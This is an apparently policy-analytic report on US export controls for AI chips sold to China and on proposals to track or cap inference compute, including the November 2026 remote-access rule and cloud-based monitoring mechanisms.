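Later that month, the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. The government relied on a separate rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, and the Bureau's TPP thresholds stayed the same. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any of its other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Memory bandwidth thus became a factor in American policy on AI chips through a requirement placed on one company.

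The requirement stopped sales only briefly. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration said it would approve H20 exports, though it allowed only limited quantities. But by December, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 to encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

That month, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 uses the same processing die as the H100, with more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls it almost six times as powerful as the H20. By the TPP formula, the ratio is closer to 6.7. The H200's memory bandwidth, 4.8 terabytes per second, is only 20 per cent higher than the H20's, so one user would get at most 69 tokens a second from the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 57 on the H20. Allowing H200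 sales therefore helped training and large-batch serving much more than it helped generate a single long answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau would now consider applications for China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H200 and AMD's MI325X fit within these limits. The rule attaches several conditions:

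- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the exports.
- Total exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military users may not have access.

The government also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China.

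Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China began to admit some in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

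On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter. The day before the announcement, the US government had issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

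It is unclear how much computing power China gained as a result. AsiaOne, using Reuters reporting, says that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a third of the price of the weaker H20. Either Nvidia recorded many of those sales in other periods or places, or the estimate is too high.

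### The case for a ban

Somala argued that the United States was restricting the wrong thing, because more inference capacity lets a country improve its AI faster as well as use it more widely. Inference also suits the chips China has, since many of its supposed 10,000-chip clusters are really scattered groups that are poor for a large training run but good enough to serve separate requests.

He also argued for acting early. Export controls take one or two years to have their full effect because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, which depends more on memory bandwidth than training does. Over two years, bandwidth grows only about 1.6-fold while processing rates grow about threefold, so an older chip loses less of its value for inference than for training. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current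 generation's inference performance. Every H20 sold before a ban would therefore remain useful for years.

His argument about efficiency is much weaker. He notes that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1, and calculates that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than make up for having 1/15 of the hardware. But o1's price included any profit OpenAI took, so it is a poor measure of the compute o1 used. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could adopt them.

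The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a legal argument in April 2025, shortly before the licence requirement. US rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion single-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would be enough to meet this definition. To stay below the limit, the three Chinese buyers would have had to split their order across nearly 500 separate clusters, which few companies would choose to do.

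IFP also presented evidence that H20s had already been used for training. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, and the model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With fewer than 2,700 H20s, training would have taken between four and nine months, and IFP thought nine was much more realistic than four. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months. IFP concluded that Tencent probably had a larger cluster, which would make it an illegal supercomputer.

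The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. IFP acknowledges that the instructions mentioning H20s cover only fine-tuning, so Tencent could have done the pre-training on other chips. The limit of 2,700 chips also depends on how one counts single-precision operations. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, a format that is faster but less precise than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 performs only 44 trillion operations per second, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips. A cluster just below that size could have trained Hunyuan-Large in about five months at 40 per cent of its rated speed, which is slow but not implausible.

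The stronger argument that H20s help with training is that inference is now part of training, as IFP notes. A company could use H20s to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and use its scarcer H800s or H100s to update the weights. The H20 would be best suited to this when the attempts are long. When they are short, a developer can process them in large batches, and the H20's low processing rate becomes a handicap again.

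IFP described the $16 billion order for 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, based on Colossus's 200,000 chips. The order equals about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus, in processing rate, but about 1.6 million H100s, or eight Colossuses, in memory bandwidth. It would therefore look far larger to a regulator concerned about long reasoning than to one concerned about training.

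IFP also argued that making H20s reduced the supply of chips to customers in the United States and allied countries, regardless of how the H20s were used. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so H20s took up production capacity that could have served those customers. The January 2026 rule addresses this with supply conditions, but the exporter itself must certify that American customers will not face delays.

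### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in government argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied for months on these grounds. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler similarly defended the January rule by saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

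On this view, a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia keeps writing software for Nvidia's chips and gives less business to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. A ban might slow Chinese AI for a few years but leave China with a chip industry that the United States could no longer influence. The conditions in the January rule are supposed to limit the harm from these sales in the meantime.

IFP's report on the H200 disputes the premise that American chips would replace domestic ones in China. It estimated that China's AI chip output, measured by computing power, would be only 1 to 4 per cent of US output in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. IFP argued that Chinese companies would buy everything Huawei could produce anyway, so American chips would add to China's supply. It also expected Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules, whatever Washington did.

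IFP calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026, measured by processing rate. Unlimited H200 exports could reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. The report also found that, per dollar, the H200 offered about as much memory bandwidth as the B300, the best chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but only 70 per cent as much processing. Chinese buyers of H200s would therefore pay little more than American buyers of newer chips for inference limited by memory.

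According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department approved only 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of these were H200s, they would have the processing rate of 5.9 million H20s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.1 million H20s. Nobody has published how many of the approved chips arrived.

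The 50 per cent cap is looser than it sounds because it is based on all US sales since the chip's launch, so an older chip with large past US sales, like the H200, starts with a generous allowance. The safeguards on buyers have also drawn criticism. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

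China's restrictions complicate both positions. Beijing held up H200s while its companies were short of computing power, which supports IFP's view that American sales would not persuade China to give up on domestic chips. The delay also suggests that Chinese officials thought Nvidia's chips would take business from Chinese manufacturers, much as Huang had claimed. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because Beijing had not yet restricted them, but that expectation proved too simple.

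The commercial benefit to Nvidia was small. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. A more open market would have brought in more, but Nvidia did not need sales in China to fund its next generation of chips.

### Would a chip made only for inference slip through?

A chip designed for one kind of inference can emphasise either processing or memory. A chip made for reading long prompts needs a high processing rate but can use cheaper, slower memory. Its high TPP would put it above the 2023 thresholds even though its maker never meant it for training.

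A chip designed for writing needs high memory bandwidth more than computing power, and could lead to the same kind of dispute as the H20. A hypothetical chip might perform 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second on an 800-square-millimetre die and read 8 terabytes per second from memory. Its TPP would be 2,000 and its performance density 2.5, so it would fall below every threshold in the 2023 rule. It could write up to 114 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model, twice as many as the H20.

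The January 2026 limit on memory bandwidth wouldn't stop this chip. The limit affects how the Bureau reviews applications for chips that already need a licence, and this chip wouldn't need one under the TPP thresholds. If Nvidia made it, the April 2025 letter would apply. To require a licence from a company without such a letter, the Bureau would have to send one or show that the buyer was building a supercomputer.

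For chips that do need a licence, the rule guards better against designs made for China. It caps exports at half of American sales, so a chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero. A manufacturer could no longer slightly weaken a restricted chip and apply to sell it only to Chinese customers.

The definition of memory bandwidth leaves another gap because it counts only DRAM, the type of memory that normally sits beside the processor. DRAM includes the fast stacked memory on the H20 and the cheaper kind on gaming cards. Some inference chips keep the model's weights in SRAM, a much faster memory built into the processor. An early chip from the American company Groq has about 230 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at about 80 terabytes per second, none of which would count towards the limit. But the chip needs a licence anyway, because it performs about 750 trillion 8-bit operations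 per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. It would also take about 300 of these chips to hold the 70-billion-parameter model. SRAM designs are therefore a smaller gap in practice than the wording of the rule suggests, unless a company builds one with a low processing rate.

IFP proposed two ways to close the main gap. The Bureau could add a separate threshold for memory bandwidth, alongside those for TPP and performance density. Or it could restrict data-centre chips that include high-bandwidth memory (fast, stacked memory) if that memory would need a licence when sold separately. The United States had restricted separate sales of this memory to China in December 2024, but Nvidia could still ship it there as part of an H20.

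A bandwidth threshold would be easier to adjust, but a manufacturer could again design a chip just below it. Buyers can also combine chips. Two chips with 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth can each hold half of a model's weights and together generate text almost as fast as one chip with 4, if the connection between them is fast enough. The performance density limit discourages this kind of splitting for processing, but the rules have no equivalent for memory. A limit on each chip can therefore make inference more expensive for Chinese companies, but it does not cap how much inference capacity they can assemble.

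## Can inference capacity be tracked or capped?

Limits on individual chips don't stop a company from buying or renting as many permitted chips as it can afford. Researchers have therefore proposed counting inference in each request to a model, in customers' cloud accounts, or across all the chips in a data centre. In November 2026, the United States began adding up the chips available to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

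### Counting the compute behind a request

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted model thresholds to account for inference compute per request. A model below the training threshold could still qualify if it used a lot of inference compute to answer a request. Legal duties would still apply to a model and its developer, and only the number that triggers them would change.

A regulator would need an exchange rate to combine training and inference compute. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP reasons for 100 times as long as an ordinary answer takes. It would count as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if two orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if one order replaces one. Both rates are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks, but only the second would put the model above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used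 in American laws. The rate also varies by task, so any single formula would overrate the model on some tasks and underrate it on others.

A developer also can't know how much inference compute people will use. A customer can imitate o3's high setting in the ARC test by sending 1,024 ordinary requests and choosing among the answers, and each request would look modest on its own. If the weights are public, the developer has no control over the number of attempts. A threshold based on the developer's settings therefore reflects the product as sold, which may be much less capable than the system a determined user can build from it.

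Ord suggests setting a lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length, which would need no formula. If the EU lowered its threshold tenfold for such models, to 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 14 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would cross it. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of chip costs, a run of that size costs about $700,000, so the rule would apply to many small firms that the present threshold exempts. The regulator would also have to define which models count. Some models learn to reason from another model's outputs with very little reinforcement learning, so a definition based on the training method would miss them. The lower threshold is still easy to administer, because developers know their training compute before release. It would cover more models that can make good use of inference, but it would not measure how much inference they use.

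### Records kept by cloud providers

Caputo proposed that cloud providers keep records of large inference use. The idea extends earlier work on training, and Ansari traces it to Egan and Heim, who argued that the US government should require compute providers to check the identity of customers developing advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles: securing models and hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing the rules by withdrawing access. Heim and colleagues thought providers could tell how much compute a job used, and whether it was large-scale training or inference, from information they mostly have already and without reading customers' data.

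Two kinds of company could keep such records. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer has and for how long, but may not know which model runs on them. A company that sells access to a model knows how many tokens each customer uses. A regulator who receives only the token count can't convert it into FLOP without knowing how many active parameters the model has. Processing a billion tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a model with 40 billion active parameters and ten times as much on one with 400 billion.

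Ansari points out that customer checks for training concern a few large, identifiable buyers with long jobs, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by software. Inference is also easier to divide among providers. Because the requests are independent, a customer who wants 750 chips for inference can rent 75 from each of ten providers with almost no slowdown. Dividing a conventional training run this way would slow it badly. A reporting threshold would therefore work better for training than for inference, unless the providers pool their records.

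Even a complete record would not reliably reveal some dangers. A shopping service with a million daily users, each using 10,000 tokens from a model with 40 billion active parameters, uses 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. In the earlier example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run at 10,000 times its usual inference, a hundred very hard tasks would use 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Someone seeking a hundred excellent answers about a weapon would therefore use less compute than the shopping service uses in six hours. Any threshold low enough to flag that person would also flag large numbers of ordinary businesses. The records are better suited to finding actors who could run very many agents or automate a large research programme.

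### Limits on the chips themselves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. It is a draft treaty, meant to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. To make the ban enforceable, any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used. Existing AI services could continue, so the treaty would track inference capacity without capping inference.

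The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the training ban. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about six months to perform 10²³. Anyone training secretly on undeclared chips would need many such clusters working together, or a long time. The separate limit on post-training also matters, because DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would have exceeded it.

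The same 16 chips are far more useful for inference. They have enough memory for a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. If the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, the chips can generate about 1.7 billion tokens a day while running at 10 per cent of their rated speed. That is enough for 17,000 tasks with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each. The draft treaty would prevent an undeclared cluster of this size from producing a new frontier model in a useful time, but it would not stop the owner from using an existing model heavily.

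In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP per model and inference at 10²⁰ operations per second per AI system. The inference cap matches the reporting threshold for clusters in the rescinded American executive order and equals the combined rated speed of about 101,000 H100s.

The effect of such a cap depends heavily on what counts as one system. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second with a 40-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10¹² operations per second, so a cap on each agent would never matter in practice. A cap on all the agents working for one company would limit how much research or how many cyberattacks they could carry out, but it would also restrict a company that used its chips to answer questions from the public. To limit only the first use, a regulator would have to decide when many copies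 of a model are acting together, for example because they share a goal, a memory or a manager.

One advantage of counting operations per second rather than completed operations is that an inspector can work out the maximum from the number and type of chips. The drawback is that idle chips count too, so a data centre that needs all its chips only in its busiest hour would count the same as one with the same chips that ran at full speed all day.

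### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said when announcing the rule that it aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

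Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but apparently could rent time on them abroad. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but a company that could rent computing power had less reason to smuggle hardware.

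Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of a group of covered chips. The rule applies to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will consider each application separately, so access above 12 million may still be lawful with a licence.

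The new requirement also applies to chips already in place. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if nobody moves them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that whoever holds the chips can therefore need a licence, even if another company imported them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

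Operators that already give restricted companies a "significant volume" of compute must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Applying by that date is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the threshold of 12 million.

The rule has a large exemption for chips in American data centres. National Law Review notes that these chips have never been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. Access is therefore limited by place as well as by amount, so a Chinese company might in principle rent more chips in Virginia than it could in Malaysia.

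Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Shipments to recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS every month. The reports must include the parties, destination, product, quantity and TPP (National Law Review, 2026). They could gradually give the US government a register of American companies' capacity in those countries, though they won't show how much of it customers use for inference.

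### Linked sites and customers' customers

The rule counts "linked data centres" together so that an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. Data centres are linked if they are connected, even only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether an operator must also add together the access it gives to unrelated Chinese customers.

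The definition fits an operator with many sites better than a customer with many suppliers. A Chinese company might rent 750 H100s from each of ten independent data centres, for a total of 7,500. If the sites do not count as linked, each stays below the threshold. The company could not easily use them for one large training run, but it could divide independent requests among all ten. BIS might argue that the sites are linked because the company's own software balances the workload between them. The ten operators might not know about one another.

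Exporters of the chips must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any customer has a direct or indirect owner in a restricted country. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. In January, BIS had already required remote users to be screened for chips exported to China. The new rule extends this duty to data centres anywhere abroad.

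According to the rule's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may also be necessary when the data centre's customer is not from a restricted country but trains AI models for a company that is, takes part in such training, or provides models to it. An operator in Singapore might therefore need to know which companies buy answers from a start-up that rents its servers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients that later use above the threshold would require a licence, even if the shipment itself does not.

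### What can 750 H100s do?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12 million. According to National Law Review's calculation, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72, would also exceed it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and has now formally repealed it.

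Used for training, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on 9.6 trillion tokens. Repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take roughly four months. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 13 months. The limit rules out quickly training one of the largest models, but leaves enough compute to train one that would have been near the frontier at the end of 2024.

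The same chips can also support a large amount of inference. At a tenth of their rated speed, 750 H100s running a finished model with 40 billion active parameters generate about 80 billion tokens a day, and at 5 per cent they generate 40 billion. The higher figure is enough for 8 million people using 10,000 tokens each, or for 800,000 tasks with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each. It could also support about 18,500 agents writing continuously at 50 tokens per second, although the chips might run out of memory first if the agents work on very long texts.

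The two capacity proposals and the American rule operate at very different scales:

| Limit | H100s | Time to train with 10²⁴ FLOP | Tokens a day in use | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 5 years | 1.7 billion | Cluster must be in a declared facility |
| American rule of November 2026 | 757 | 39 days | 81 billion | Licence needed, for access by companies from restricted countries |
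| Aguirre's cap | about 101,000 | 7 hours | 11 trillion | Prohibited |

All the token figures assume a model with 40 billion active parameters and chips running at 10 per cent of their rated speed, while the training times assume 40 per cent of rated speed. Aguirre's cap applies to running a system, so its entry in the training column only shows the size of the equivalent cluster.

Aggregate TPP, like a single chip's TPP, measures training capacity better than inference capacity. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory 43 per cent faster. A data centre can therefore replace 750 H100s with 750 H200s, generate up to 43 per cent more text on tasks limited by memory speed, and stay just as far below the threshold.

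The H20 appears not to count towards the limit. The rule counts only chips in certain export-control categories, and the H20's processing rate and performance density keep it just outside them. An overseas data centre could therefore give a Chinese company access to thousands of H20s without using up any of the 12 million, even though the H20 is best suited to long reasoning. BIS can tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items, which may give it a way to respond, but the general threshold has no such safeguard.

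### How the rule treats training and inference

The main threshold applies to the processing power that a restricted company can access, whether the company trains a new model, runs an existing one or leaves the chips idle. BIS therefore doesn't need to find out what a chip is doing, which is one of the hardest problems in monitoring inference.

The same distinction arises when a company provides access to a model rather than to chips. Suppose a start-up runs a 40-billion-parameter model in Singapore and sells a Chinese customer a billion tokens a day. About nine or ten H100s running at 10 per cent of their rated speed could produce that much, which is equivalent to roughly 150,000 TPP, or about 1 per cent of the threshold. But if the start-up served the customer from a shared pool of 1,000 chips, one could also argue that the customer had access to the whole pool, or 15.8 million TPP, which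 is well above the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise their own way to measure aggregate TPP across their customers.

BIS made one exception for a particular use. No licence is needed if the exporter reports the arrangement and the data centre provides the compute only for "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content. The definition covers only systems designed and used exclusively for that purpose, and it excludes anything that generates new content.

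Recommender systems use a lot of computing power but do not write code or answer scientific questions, so the exception spares a common business use that has little to do with the risks that concern BIS. It is also the part of the rule that depends most on monitoring, because chips that rank videos can later run a language model. An exporter that relies on the exception has to trust the data centre, and the data centre has to know what its customer's software does. Checking the customer's identity does not show whether the data centre is trustworthy or what the software does.

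### Does BIS have the authority?

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad. Renting out computing power is a service, and the customer receives none of these. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the agency's regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. Critics can cite this support as evidence that BIS did not already have the power, but it is not conclusive, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

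BIS's answer is that its rule applies to chips, and that exporting or transferring them requires a licence if they will be used to provide the remote service. The argument is strongest when a manufacturer ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve restricted customers. It is weaker when an operator has owned the chips for years and merely accepts a new customer, because BIS then has to call the new contract a "transfer". If a court accepted the argument in the first case and rejected it in the second, BIS could still restrict the growth of overseas capacity but would lose much of its control over the chips already there.

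BIS's claim about past exports is still more disputed. Since October 2023, its regulations have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips sent to a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total compute. It recommends that companies in violation report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review also points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services and that BIS's later statements gave companies reason to think they could sell them.

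The older control, as BIS reads it, uses a share of the data centre rather than an amount of compute, so the two tests can give different results:

| Data centre | Chinese companies' access | Above 12 million TPP? | Main remote user under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | one company uses all 700 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s | one company uses 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | one company uses 1,000 | Yes | No |

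An operator that stays below 12 million TPP therefore cannot be sure it needs no licence. Unusually, the official announcement states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### Telling training from inference

A regulator who wants to restrict training but allow inference, as MIRI's draft treaty would, needs evidence of what the chips are doing, and network traffic provides some. If a site with 750 H100s generates 80 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, it produces 320 gigabytes of text, which an ordinary office internet connection could carry.

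Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same chips would produce far more traffic between servers. At four million tokens per step, the site would complete about 15,000 steps a day. If the servers exchanged up to 140 gigabytes of corrections after each step, every copy of the model would send about 2 petabytes a day, more than 6,000 times as much data as the text. A developer could hide some of this traffic by exchanging corrections less often. One exchange every 500 steps would cut it to about 4 terabytes a day, still 13 times as much as the text.

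The comparison assumes that the inspector can measure traffic between servers, and that each server holds a complete copy of the model when generating text. If an operator splits a very large model across several servers, ordinary inference also produces heavy traffic. But the difference in traffic is large enough that inspectors with access to the network could probably recognise conventional pre-training.

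Inspectors would have much more trouble with reinforcement learning, because a site that generates attempts for a training run does the same work as one that answers customers. They could look for regular deliveries of new weights, but a company that serves customers also updates its models. To tell the two kinds of site apart, inspectors might need to know where the generated text goes and whether anyone trains on it.

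For this reason, a limit on total capacity is easier to enforce than a limit on one use of it, but it also restricts harmless uses. BIS can partly avoid this problem by applying its threshold only to companies from certain countries. That approach would not be available for a domestic cap on all companies.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Much of what a government would need to monitor inference already exists in some form, because cloud companies must bill customers and stop abuse. Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms into those that produce evidence (monitoring), those that establish whether the evidence is reliable (verification), and those that restrict what users or systems can do (enforcement). He rated how close each was to deployment, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a less detailed survey of Amazon's Bedrock service.

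| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Token counts, reasoning-token counts, service region, customer identity | Signed records of tool use, reports of capability tests, source records, readable reasoning | Access control, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, agent permissions, isolated tools, shutdown |
| Two to three years | Logs of which experts a model activates | Proof that a model ran in a secure enclave | None |
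| Five to ten years | None | Cryptographic proofs of inference, hardware certificates for each output | None |
| Speculative | Energy and cost per request | None | None |

Ansari counts fifteen of the twenty as deployable now, meaning that at least one major provider sells or runs the underlying technology. That does not mean a government could rely on it. For example, providers can report which region handled a request, but such a report only shows where they routed the request and does not prove which chips did the work.

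When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, matching Ansari on five and rating the other two, signed records of tool use and readable reasoning, one step more cautiously. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That score gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit it falls to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few to say much about how reliable the other thirteen ratings are.

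Some ratings are also debatable by Ansari's own definitions. He calls energy monitoring speculative, a category for ideas with no working technology, but acknowledges that data centres have power meters and that chips report their own power use. Providers have chosen not to show customers the energy used per request. A government that wanted only a site's total energy use could probably get it much sooner than the rating suggests.

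The simplest mechanisms for tracking inference are the most useful. All four providers count the tokens in each request, and they can count reasoning tokens separately from the final answer. An authority could require monthly totals by customer and model without new technology. These totals would miss some compute, because providers sometimes use a small draft model to propose tokens for the main model to check, and the draft model's work does not appear as extra output. Ansari considered a mechanism for counting this compute but left it out because he found too little research and no commercial product.

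Ansari concludes that the mechanisms' current readiness holds only if the company running the model is willing to comply and its users have limited to moderate abilities. He rates no mechanism adequate against a state that runs models itself and wants to conceal that. Token counts come from the operator's own software, so an operator can leave out a customer it wants to hide. Most of the methods that would let an outsider check the counts, such as cryptographic proofs, need more development.

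His evidence also comes from large American companies that sell access to models. It shows less about a data centre in Southeast Asia that rents out chips and lets customers install their own software, the case the November rule is meant to address. Such an operator may know who its customers are and how many chips they rent, but have no token counts.

### Privacy, private hardware and ordinary use

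Counting compute does not require anyone to read users' questions. A cloud company can report that a customer used 3,000 chips for a month without revealing what the customer used them for. Privacy becomes a serious problem when an authority wants to know the purpose, because someone would have to examine prompts, answers or reasoning to distinguish a hospital's research from an attempt to design a pathogen.

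AI services differ in how long they keep usage logs. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally stores abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can arrange for it to keep no data. Google normally keeps its logs for 90 days. A law requiring long storage of full conversations would conflict with the privacy some customers pay for and create a valuable target for thieves. Keeping only monthly totals for usage above a fairly high threshold would intrude much less, but would miss a user who needs just a few dangerous answers.

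Neither kind of record covers open-weight models on private hardware. A single server with eight H100s can hold a 400-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. If 40 billion of those parameters are active for each token, the server can generate about 850 million tokens a day at a tenth of its rated speed, enough for 8,500 tasks with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each. The server is below even MIRI's limit of 16 chips, and no cloud provider sees its use. A government could register servers when companies sell them, but it would also have to trace resales and find the machines already in private hands.

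Small models are even harder to track because they run on consumer hardware. Ansari acknowledges that his commercial ratings leave a gap around private and local use, and warns that controls at cloud platforms are less effective there. Registering every laptop that can run a model would be much more intrusive than registering data centres, and would reveal little because almost all of those laptops would be used for other things.

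A fixed limit on inference hardware allows more useful work as developers generate more tokens per chip. If a developer doubles that number, a limit of 750 H100s allows twice as many agents as before. Lowering the limit every year would correct for this, but it would also cover more and more ordinary companies, whose demand for AI is growing too.

These difficulties affect large operators least. Running a million agents takes enough chips, electricity and staff that the operation is hard to hide, and the operator probably buys from suppliers that already keep detailed accounts. Governments can therefore track the largest concentrations of inference capacity with methods that mostly exist, if they have jurisdiction over the suppliers and are willing to inspect.

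## What could trigger oversight other than training compute?

A legal trigger determines which developers or models are subject to extra requirements, such as testing and reporting. Instead of training compute, legislators could base the trigger on a model's test results, its developer's spending, the purposes people use it for, or the abilities of a product that another company builds around it.

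| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models with costly training runs, before release | Smaller models that rely on heavy inference |
| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities in a model of any size | Abilities that testers did not look for or spend enough to bring out |
| Developer's spending | Internal use, poor security and small models at large companies | Small developers, and people who run open-weight models |
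| Purpose of use | Harm in settings that legislators foresaw | New uses, and dangers that arise before release |
| Finished system | Abilities that come from the software and tools around a model | Private systems, and companies that regulators do not know about |
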